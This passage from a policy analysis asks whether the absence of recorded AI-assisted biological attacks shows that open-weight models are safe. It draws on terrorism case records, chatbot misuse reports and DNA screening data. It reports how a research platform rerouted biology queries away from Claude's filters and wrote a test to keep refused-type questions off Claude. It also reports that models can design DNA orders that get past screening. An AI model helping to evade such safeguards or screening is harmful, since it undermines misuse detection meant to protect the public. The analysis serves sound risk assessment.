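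People noticed several of these events at the time but took them for something else. When the cult sprayed anthrax from its Tokyo headquarters in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Officials took a sample, but scientists did not identify the bacteria until years later. Australian authorities fined cult members in 1993 for carrying dangerous chemicals on a flight. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local resident who had raised the alarm and whose wife was gravely ill from the gas. Japanese police were also reluctant to investigate the cult because it had legal status as a religious corporation.

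Residents near Aum Shinrikyo's compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and by November the police had found chemical traces of sarin in the soil there. A national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but the cult expected a raid and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

At the start of 1994, public records showed no biological attempts by Aum, although the cult had been making them since 1990. The failed attempts became public only after the arrests in 1995. The probability of detection was therefore close to zero for several years and then rose sharply, and anyone who in 1994 took the lack of reports as evidence that there had been no attempts would have been wrong. Failures can also remain obscure after they become public. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the cult's biological programme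 received far less attention than its chemical attacks.

Aum's history also supports the objection about success per try, because a count of the cult's attempts does not show how deadly they could have been. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS that drew on interviews with cult members. At the study's launch, he explained the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). If better advice had made up for that missing experience, the same number of attempts might have killed many more people. Transformer reports that the Tokyo attack itself could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands if the cult had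 released the sarin as it first intended.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 had almost none of these visible stages. Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher suspected of sending them, did not need to buy the bacteria, build a laboratory or learn a new skill, and preparing the spores would have looked like ordinary work. Building records showed that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory before the letters went out, but investigators treated this as important only years later. Even the first letters, postmarked 18 September, did not serve as a warning. Doctors diagnosed the first case in early October, and the second batch went out within days.

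An open-weight model would help novices most. Unlike Ivins, a novice has to learn techniques, buy equipment and find somewhere to work, and so has many more chances to attract attention. The letters are therefore weak evidence against using precursors to watch for novices, though they are stronger evidence against relying on precursors to reveal a trained insider. A virologist who already had a laboratory and lacked a single piece of knowledge could get it from a downloaded model and leave about as few traces as Ivins did.

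## What plots and attempts involving AI have been recorded?

Some people who plan violence with an AI model's help are caught or leave their chat logs behind, and police, prosecutors and researchers have described dozens of such cases since the start of 2025. Most of those with public details involve bombs, knives or guns, and the tool is usually ChatGPT, a closed model.

### What the databases count as help

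Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, had counted more than 30 public cases by July 2026, according to its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The organisation links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. Its tracker covers cases in which AI was an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Mass violence includes school shootings with no political aim, which a terrorism database would normally leave out. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), by the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, adds that the help went to "a real plot or attack", so propaganda alone presumably doesn't qualify.

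Neither text gives a start date, a breakdown by weapon or a rule for linking a death to an AI tool, so the death toll is easy to misread. It seems to count everyone who died in attacks where the killer had consulted AI, not only the people who would still be alive if the killer hadn't.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) uses a narrower database, limited to plots and attacks in 2025 that terrorists or violent extremists planned with AI's help. Broekaert and Webber found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects from avoiding detection to making explosives, to draw the attack they were planning, and to refine their plans in conversation, for instance about how to get materials. They describe a "notable rise" in such cases during the year. Many of these cases are probably also in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, so adding the two totals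 would count them twice.

Other researchers count far more loosely. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study by MEMRI, an institute that monitors extremist media, which covers propaganda as well as attacks. One of the study's main examples is the 2025 New Year's Day attack in New Orleans, in which a driver killed 14 people on Bourbon Street. Broekaert and Clarke report that the technology involved was a pair of smart glasses, which the attacker wore to scout the area beforehand. If Tech Against Terrorism also counts New Orleans, this one debatable case accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths it records.

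Encouragement is just as hard to classify. Varga (2026) reports in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 had exchanged about five thousand messages with Replika, a companion chatbot. This was a year before ChatGPT was released, so a count that includes emotional support has at least one case from before the current models, though a count of planning help might have none.

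### What attackers used AI for

In January 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. His training gave him other ways to learn about explosives, so the chatbot may have done little more than save him time.

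Four months later a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three classmates. Varga reports that the attacker had used ChatGPT during six months of preparation and had drafted a manifesto with it. Stabbing somebody takes no technical knowledge, so if ChatGPT made a difference, it was probably by helping to keep the plan going over those six months, which is hard to establish from a chat log.

Technical help could matter more with bombs. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had researched explosives with a chatbot. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) reports that New York police arrested a man in June 2025 for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and that he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. Neither account names the model. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, Indian investigators reportedly accused the main suspect in their charge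 sheet of using ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a rocket, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. The mention of YouTube suggests that at least some of this information was available without AI.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first ChatGPT account months earlier over talk of gun violence. The lawsuits that followed describe the chatbot mainly as a confidant that tracked the attacker's grievances and sympathised with them. People who count AI-assisted attacks may disagree about whether that makes it an "operational assistant".

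Wells reviewed the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases in September 2025 and concluded that no public case showed AI providing a capability that was hard to get by other means. Wells also doubts that at least two of the three were terrorism. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) likewise find limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do.

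In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Hadley answers that speed and ease matter even when the facts are public, and contrasts finding a bomb-making manual with having "a bomb-making coach". Breaking Defense makes a similar argument by comparing two attacks. The Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombers killed five, and the article attributes much of the difference to the Oklahoma City bombers' better knowledge, planning and logistics.

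A chatbot's help could matter much more to some would-be attackers than to others. A soldier with explosives training loses little if the chatbot refuses, but a teenager who would otherwise have got stuck and given up might finish with its help. The case reports don't show how often such help makes the difference, because they describe what people asked and not what they would have done without an answer.

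### Two cases that may involve poison

On 19 June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had been writing to ChatGPT for almost two months. They believe he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the warning to Brazil. At his home, officers found four bottles of substances they couldn't identify. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says that he left custody without charges on 13 August and that investigators were still waiting for laboratory results in September. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

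In the other case, a man in Charlotte, in the United States, is suing OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to The Patriot KEIB AM 1150's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The police have investigated, but the claim about ChatGPT is one side's account in a lawsuit.

Neither case is a good example of the attacks people fear from open-weight models. The Charlotte allegation concerns a single victim. The Brazilian police suspect wider plans to attack schools, churches and police officers, but they have not said that the bottles were connected to those plans.

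### The record by weapon

The table sorts twelve cases that have enough public detail to identify a weapon. Besides those already described, it includes three others:

- A 16-year-old in Tira, Israel, consulted a chatbot before trying to stab police officers.
- The man suspected of starting the Palisades fire in California in 2025 had ChatGPT make pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire.
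- Police raided the apartment of a "doomsday prepper" in a bomb case involving ChatGPT, and 80 properties had to be evacuated, as Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reports.

| Weapon | Cases | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Las Vegas, Palm Springs, New York, Delhi, the "doomsday prepper" | ChatGPT in three, unnamed in two |
| Knife | Pirkkala, Tira | ChatGPT in one, unnamed in one |
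| Gun | Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT |
| Vehicle | New Orleans | Smart glasses |
| Fire | Palisades | ChatGPT |
| Poison or unidentified substance | Charlotte, Brazil | ChatGPT in both |

Ten of the twelve recorded cases are conventional, two may involve poison, and none involves a known biological agent. These proportions are rough because reporters chose the cases. If anything, their selection should favour biology, since a biological plot involving a chatbot would be widely reported.

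Taken together, the recorded plots and attempts involving AI look much like terrorism without it. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bomb were used in more than 80% of all terrorist attacks in the past decade. In the European Union, most attacks and plots in 2025 were simple and involved individuals or small cells, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

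A comparison with chemical and biological plots before 2023 would be more useful, but no data series allows it. START's CBRN database stops in mid-2024. It also leaves out ordinary crime, so it would exclude the Charlotte case and perhaps the Brazilian one. No public count would yet show even a doubling of such plots in 2025.

### Has anyone used an open-weight model?

None of the twelve cases involves a known open-weight model. The closest example comes from Nigeria. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises the researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Both factions of the group used several AI models to plan attacks, design explosive devices and fix weapons. Trusted operators worked in dedicated teams, and trainers came from abroad. The tools included ChatGPT,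 Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as DeepSeek and Meta AI, whose developers have published model weights.

Boko Haram may not have downloaded any models. DeepSeek and Meta also offer theirs as chatbots that run on the companies' own computers, and the summary does not specify which version the group used. Juelich also found the group open to mass-casualty weapons, which is worrying in an organisation that already has AI teams. But the interviewees described conventional warfare, and Juelich suggests that for now AI may help only with planning and troubleshooting.

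Open-weight models may be missing from the record because people planning violence rarely use them, as they already have ChatGPT on their phones. It is also possible that they do use them and nobody finds out. Undetected use is more plausible among plotters whom police never suspect than among people who carry out an attack. After a bombing or shooting, investigators usually search the attacker's devices and could find a downloaded model there. The absence of open-weight models from the records of completed attacks therefore suggests that few of these attackers used one.

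This weakens the quiet record as evidence that open-weight models are safe. If violent people have mostly used closed chatbots, open-weight models have been tested much less than the time since DeepSeek R1's release would suggest. People can't do harm with a model they don't use, but they would have a reason to switch to open-weight models if closed ones refused more often or reported more users to the police.

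### More plots, or more chatbots in plots?

The number of recorded cases has risen since 2024. People willing to carry out attacks may be turning to AI because it makes them more dangerous, or they may be using it just as everybody else does, while investigators have started to look for it.

The second effect could be large. Extremists and other people with violent grievances carried out or planned 74 attacks in the United States in 2025, according to ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026). Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) gives 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union, for a total of 119 in one year. If three in ten of the people responsible used a chatbot while planning, just because they used one for everything else, there would be about 36 AI cases a year in these two regions alone, even if AI made nobody more dangerous.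 Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, which covers the whole world, had just over 30 cases in total by July 2026. The number of recorded cases could therefore grow several times over without any change in the threat.

The overall number of attacks also barely changed as AI use surged, which is what we would expect if AI were replacing search engines. Attacks rose from 58 to 74 in the United States and fell from 58 to 45 in the European Union, so the combined total went from 116 to 119. However, the two organisations behind these figures define their cases differently, and a total this crude can't rule out a modest effect.

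The death toll is less reassuring. The American attacks killed 50 people in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024, which is what we would expect if AI made attackers more competent. But a few large attacks dominate the toll in any single year. The New Orleans truck attack, which the attacker's smart glasses did not make more lethal, would account for 14 of the 50 deaths.

Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would appear in more investigations as ordinary people came to rely on it, and warned that analysts would struggle to tell innovative uses from everyday ones. Changes in police work will make this harder. Varga recommends that officials who assess threatening people ask all of them which AI platforms they use, how often and for what. That is sensible advice, but the number of recorded cases involving AI would jump wherever officials followed it. Lawsuits may have the same effect, because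 families who sue an AI company have a reason to search chat logs that nobody would have opened before.

The main evidence for the first reading is Boko Haram, which trains specialists and restricts access to AI by rank. This goes well beyond habit, and the group must think it is getting something in return. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, cites such findings as evidence that AI is a "force multiplier" for terrorists, but acknowledges that some scholars still see their use of it as experimental and the risk as overstated. Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI faster and have clearly profited from it, especially in fraud. If AI had improved terrorists' results as much, its effect should be easier to see by now.

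Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI probably won't cause many more attacks, but that many more attacks will involve it. The evidence so far supports this for conventional weapons. Some terrorists are also plainly willing to try new tools, contrary to the claim that they are too conservative to do so. They might well use a model that could really help with a biological weapon.

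### What the missing biological attempts add

The conventional cases show that plotters who consult AI do get discovered, so the absence of biological plots among them is some evidence that such plots are rare. To estimate how strong that evidence is, suppose that none of about 30 cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker involved a chemical or biological weapon. This fits the cases with public details, except possibly the two poisonings. Such weapons account for less than 0.3% of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. If plotters with AI chose them 0.3% of the time, the chance of finding none among 30 would be 0.997³⁰, or 91%. If AI had made plotters ten times as likely to choose them, the chance would still be 40%.

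The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, which would lower a 50% belief in the tenfold shift to roughly 30%. By the rule of three, 30 cases rule out only a share above 10%. The record is therefore strong evidence against chatbots steering large numbers of violent people towards germs and poisons, but only mild evidence against a tenfold increase in a very small share.

Safeguards could explain part of the absence. Heath notes that AI companies focus their risk frameworks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on hacking, so someone who asked a closed chatbot for biological help may have given up after a refusal. This explanation is weaker for chemical weapons. The 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested, most of them open-weight, refused questions about explosives far more often than questions about improvised chemical weapons. Yet the known plotters asked mostly about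 explosives, which suggests that they wanted bombs.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, since they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Even though the Delhi bombing was widely known, the claim about ChatGPT appeared in a charge sheet six months after the explosion. DW reports that security agencies often don't disclose how a suspect used AI. They have reason to say even less about a foiled biological plot.

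If only 3% of AI-assisted biological plots reached public sources, as Righetti's interviews suggest for ricin, there could have been as many as 100 plots even if none appeared in those sources. That is an upper limit, not an estimate, and most of the plots would probably fail, as nearly all earlier ones did. Police and intelligence agencies may know the real number.

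## What do queries, purchases and forum posts reveal, and to whom?

A would-be attacker may ask a chatbot for instructions, order supplies or boast to strangers online long before any prosecution. AI companies, suppliers and forum moderators see some of this activity but publish little about it, and most of what looks suspicious to them comes from people who mean no harm.

### Questions to chatbots

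In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. The company says it alerts the police when it considers a danger credible. The law does not require it to report such cases, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

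"Hundreds" is hard to turn into a rate because Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder spreads them over the year since then. Neither gives a number for any earlier period, so the figure can't show whether such questions have become more common.

People also ask about weapons far more often than they try to make them. Righetti's inputs imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year to make a virus for use as a weapon. Even if everyone behind those attempts had used ChatGPT and OpenAI had noticed them all, they would make up less than 1% of 300 users. The rest would presumably include students, novelists, people testing the chatbot and a few who wanted to poison somebody they knew.

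Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is much more specific. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons:

- One sought help with a grant application for experiments to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A military research institute was to host the work. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked the request.
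- Another exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company thinks they gave limited help.
- A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through.
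- A fourth scientist compiled an atlas of venom molecules to find new painkillers, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse.
- A fifth redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts but writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". All of this work could also serve medicine. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said nobody at the company knew whether the chikungunya research was "meant to be weaponised". But Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who read the cases before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber may be right, but the published details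 don't establish it. Even the scientists might not know whether their work is meant for weapons. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

So nobody can say how many of these five alarms were false, even after a long investigation. Anthropic also picked them as the most notable cases it had found, which makes them useless for estimating a rate. A better guide is the company's sweep of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. We can't multiply 35 by twelve to get a yearly figure, because many of the same projects would turn up again the next month.

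The cases also involve the wrong people for judging the quiet record, which concerns terrorists, cults and lone attackers. These scientists already had laboratories and training, and most worked with state support or at state-linked institutions. Anthropic remarks that people who state a wish to do harm are often not very sophisticated. Comparing the number of such people before and after capable models arrived would help to answer the question.

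### Why most flags are innocent

Companies could publish the number of users their filters flag, but the raw number would be a poor measure of how many people are planning an attack. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them seriously intend to make a biological weapon. The filter flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 10,000 people. Staff then read the flagged conversations. They keep 90% of the dangerous users on the list and clear 99% of the harmless ones, which leaves about eight dangerous users and 100 harmless ones.

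| | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Dangerous share | Total flagged if intent doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | rises from 10,009 to 10,018 |
| Filter and staff review | 8 | 100 | 1 in 13 | rises from 108 to 116 |

Although the filter is very accurate, more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless, because there are so many harmless people it can wrongly flag. Even after the review, twelve out of thirteen people still flagged are harmless.

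The last column matters most for the reply from warning signs. If the number of dangerous users doubled, the filter's count would rise by nine, but a count of that size typically varies by about 100 from one period to the next by chance alone. After the staff review, the rise would be eight and the chance variation about ten. The company would miss the doubling either way, and a small change to the filter or the total number of users would move the count by much more than the doubling would. A steady count of flags is therefore almost no evidence that intent has stayed the same.

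Companies can detect misuse better by looking at more than the words of a request. Anthropic took the chikungunya application more seriously because of the institute named in it, and concludes that no filter can reliably work out a user's intent from technical questions alone. It wants companies to check who their users are and to keep enough data to spot misuse. These measures would make each alarm more informative, but only for models that people reach through the company.

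### What DNA suppliers see

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from suppliers, many of which compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says suppliers should detect and refuse suspicious orders and, where appropriate, report them, while governments investigate whether a bad actor is behind them.

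The best figures on flagged orders come from *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which tested the SecureDNA screening system on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. SecureDNA found no match for 96% of them. About 1,300, or 0.85%, matched a controlled organism or a virus that infects humans, and the researchers examined each of these.

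About half of the matches came from viruses that no rule restricts. Another 0.133% of all sequences came from regulated microbes but could not make another microbe more dangerous. That leaves at most 0.26%, or roughly 400 sequences, that came from a regulated organism and might matter for disease. A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, since vaccine researchers also need such sequences. The sample includes only sequences that suppliers had agreed to make, so it omits any orders they refused.

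*Sensitivity study interpreting nucleic acid sequence screening* ran another tool, UltraSEQ, on 141,651 publicly available synthetic sequences and found a very different share. At every setting tested, UltraSEQ rated 90–92% as free of risk and 7–9% as sequences of concern that no regulation covers. The number of flagged sequences depended on the settings, most of all on how closely a sequence had to resemble a listed one, so a supplier's count can change even when its customers stay the same.

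Both studies tested how well a tool worked on a batch of sequences taken at one time, so neither can show whether worrying orders became more common after DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3. The reply needs a yearly count of orders that investigators traced to somebody with bad intentions.

Suppliers have a good security reason to publish less than outsiders would like. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that public information should not let an attacker work out which suppliers might let an order through. It would probably be safe to publish a national total but not a breakdown by company.

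Under the same goals, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those passed the tests, 28% of all companies would still miss a dangerous order, and an attacker who knew which ones could place the order undetected.

### What US law requires

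Until recently, American suppliers screened orders by choice. The government published guidance in 2010, but *Screening State of Play* calls it nonbinding and describes an industry that governed itself through a voluntary consortium. In the United States and elsewhere, the main legal pressure came from export controls, which penalise companies for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.

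On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has checked, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

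The screening duty doesn't cover people who buy with private money, which probably includes most of the lone attackers in Righetti's model. A supplier with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everybody, but it isn't required to. Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

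*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, quotes several experts who welcome the new US policy on synthetic DNA but doubt its reach. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says it will make misuse harder, though some of its wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines, and that scientists can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but isn't sure that NIST will get the money to do its part.

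The new supplier reports start too late to provide a baseline for warning signs. The first full year of data will be 2028, about three years after R1's release, and the count will rise as more suppliers join, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Most of the reports could also be false alarms. If suppliers reported every match of the kind SecureDNA found, a million sequences would produce 8,500 reports. The FBI would have to sort through them, and the public would learn the result only if the government released it.

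### Chemicals and plant poisons

Controls on chemicals cover some purchases that DNA screening misses, but they were designed for other purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals, which does little to expose one person buying a small quantity. A 2019 European Union regulation requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, but it applies only to ingredients for explosives. A buyer who looks like a business also attracts less notice, which is why Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies.

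Some poisons can be made without any unusual purchase. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accuse of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract ricin from castor beans, which would not have alerted any DNA supplier. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites an investigator who said the suspect had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance.

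This case is not among the twelve sorted by weapon earlier, and it weakens the conclusion drawn from the absence of biological plots. If it is the only chemical or biological case among the roughly 30 in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, the sample favours a tenfold rise in plotters' preference for such weapons by about 4.5 to 1. With no such case, the sample would have counted against that rise by 2.3 to 1. The sample is weak evidence either way, because one arrest can reverse the result.

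### Talk on forums

One great advantage of forum posts over the other traces is their number. Suppose that members of some extremist forums write 100 posts a month about chemical and biological weapons. Chance alone would usually change the yearly total of 1,200 by less than 6%, so a doubling would be unmistakable. Researchers could also use old posts to build a baseline from before 2023, which nobody can do for questions to chatbots.

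Posts are not independent, however, because one news story can start a thread with hundreds of replies. The FBI saw a wave of hoaxes after a widely reported anthrax scare in 1998, which suggests how strongly such talk follows the news. The Wall Street Journal's article about ChatGPT and poisons could have set off more discussion of poisons than any change in people's intentions did. To correct for this, researchers would have to separate posts that comment on events from the much rarer posts in which people describe steps of their own.

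Existing work is better at showing that extremists are interested in AI than at measuring how that interest has changed. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke traced how Islamic State supporters moved from making propaganda images to discussing models that run on their own computers. Both findings show use, but evidence about danger would require yearly counts of relevant posts and total posts from the same forums.

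Moderators, police and researchers can read public forums, but each sees less when users move to private channels. A ban on one platform may reduce the number of worrying posts there while the conversation continues elsewhere. Most posters will never attempt an attack. Research has found that most lone terrorists leak something about their plans, but it started with known terrorists and looked back at what they had said. It doesn't measure what share of people who say such things become terrorists, which is the number a moderator needs.

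AI could also reduce the number of forum posts asking for instructions. Somebody who once had to ask strangers how to make a poison can now ask a model and get an immediate answer, without other forum members seeing the question. A fall in these posts might then mean that fewer people want to make weapons, or that they are asking models instead. The second explanation becomes more plausible as models get better.

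### When the model reports to nobody

All the figures on suspicious questions come from companies that run closed models. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its developer can't see, flag or count the questions. If everyone planning an attack used such a model, a chatbot company's records would look the same whether two people were planning attacks or two hundred, so the likelihood ratio from those records would be 1. The absence of alarming questions is therefore weakest as evidence about open-weight models, whose safety is what is in dispute.

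The chikungunya case is the best evidence that people move their work to where a company can't see it. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and relied on a service that kept no record of what they wrote. Anthropic found that the platform's developers had also built a fallback to a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

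Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if the kind of question Claude refuses reached Claude. If the change worked, Anthropic would see fewer dangerous requests even though the researchers were asking as many as before.

Anthropic knew about the rerouting largely by luck, because the developers had used Claude to write much of the code for it. If they had used another model for that too, the company might have seen only the fall.

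The case is limited evidence about open-weight models because Anthropic does not name the models that received the questions. If they were closed, another company may have had a log. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people behind malicious campaigns may use different models at different stages, so each company sees only part of the work. Companies can piece some of it together by sharing their findings, as Anthropic did with the other laboratories affected.

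Nobody can reconstruct what happens on a private machine, and some of the people Anthropic investigated were already using one. A military researcher in China ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran entirely on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but not switch off the system. Neither project was biological, and Anthropic learned of the local models only because both users also used Claude.

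Better safeguards on closed models may make a drop in the number of people refused less informative, because some of those people will switch to models the company can't monitor. Suppose that 300 people a year ask a closed chatbot for help with poisons, and then a stricter filter drives a third of them to download a model instead. The company now counts 200. If the total had meanwhile risen to 390, the company would count 260 and could still report an improvement, even though more people were seeking help.

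### Materials must still be bought

A defender of open models can reply that an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, and that a supplier sees the order whichever model the buyer consulted. Wormuth, who heads NTI, calls obtaining synthetic DNA a critical point and has signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, according to Ynet. Such work takes equipment, practice and time, and other people could notice any of these.

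This is the best answer to the problem of invisible queries, and Righetti's figures can be used to estimate how much it could reveal. They imply 2.6 serious attempts a year without AI help and 5.2 with it, about a third of which would last three months. Suppose everyone who gets that far orders DNA from suppliers chosen at random, and 72% of suppliers would catch them, which is the share if Sentinel Bio's goals were just met. Investigators would then expect to confirm 1.2 malicious orders in two years without AI help and 2.4 with it. If they confirmed none, the likelihood ratio in favour of "no increase" would be about 3.3, and a 50% belief in an increase would fall to 23%. That evidence would be useful whether the attackers' models were open or closed.

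Today's evidence is much weaker than in the example, where every assumption is generous. Screening has not reached those goals, attackers don't choose suppliers at random, and people who make ricin never place such an order. A trained insider might not need to place one either. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researchers probably already had physical samples of the virus.

AI models might also help buyers avoid detection. In early 2026, Transformer reported a SecureBio test in which models designed DNA orders. Every model could produce sequences that either worked or got past screening, but none could reliably do both. If later models can, suppliers will catch a smaller share of malicious orders just as the number of such orders rises, and the count of confirmed cases could stay flat.

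The other half of the reply is that most lone terrorists have let something slip, and running a model privately does not stop anyone from boasting to a friend. It may give them less reason to, however, because they can confide in the model instead. The Tumbler Ridge attacker confided in ChatGPT, and OpenAI could at least read those conversations and close the account. If someone confides in a downloaded model, nobody else will see the conversation unless the police seize the computer.

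## Are cyber attacks frequent enough to test the claim?

Hacking avoids part of this problem because a company that loses files to a hacker often finds out, whichever model the hacker used. There are also enough victims to count. The FBI received more than a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. If complaints were independent, chance would typically change a total that large by only about 0.1%.

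Serious attacks are rarer but still common enough to count. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike* (2025) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with attacks, recorded 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024, or seven or eight a month. A single month with 15 would favour a doubled rate over an unchanged one by about 20 to 1. By comparison, it would take about 190 quiet years to get even 10 to 1 evidence against the increase in epidemics in the expert survey.

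### The base rate of cyber catastrophes

Catastrophic attacks are much harder to count, partly because people disagree about what makes one catastrophic. Deaths are a poor measure because investigators have linked so few to hacking. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that an attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before had contributed to one patient's death. Such a link is hard to establish when the patient was already ill.

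Researchers therefore usually measure cyber catastrophes in money. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. The list includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which the table below omits because a faulty software update, not an attack, caused it.

| Loss in 2025 dollars | Attacks, 1998–2024 | Per year | Attacks, 2008–2024 | Per year |
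|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $800 million | 23 | 0.85 | 7 | 0.41 |
| At least $5 billion | 12 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.18 |
| At least $10 billion | 10 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.12 |
| At least $50 billion | 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

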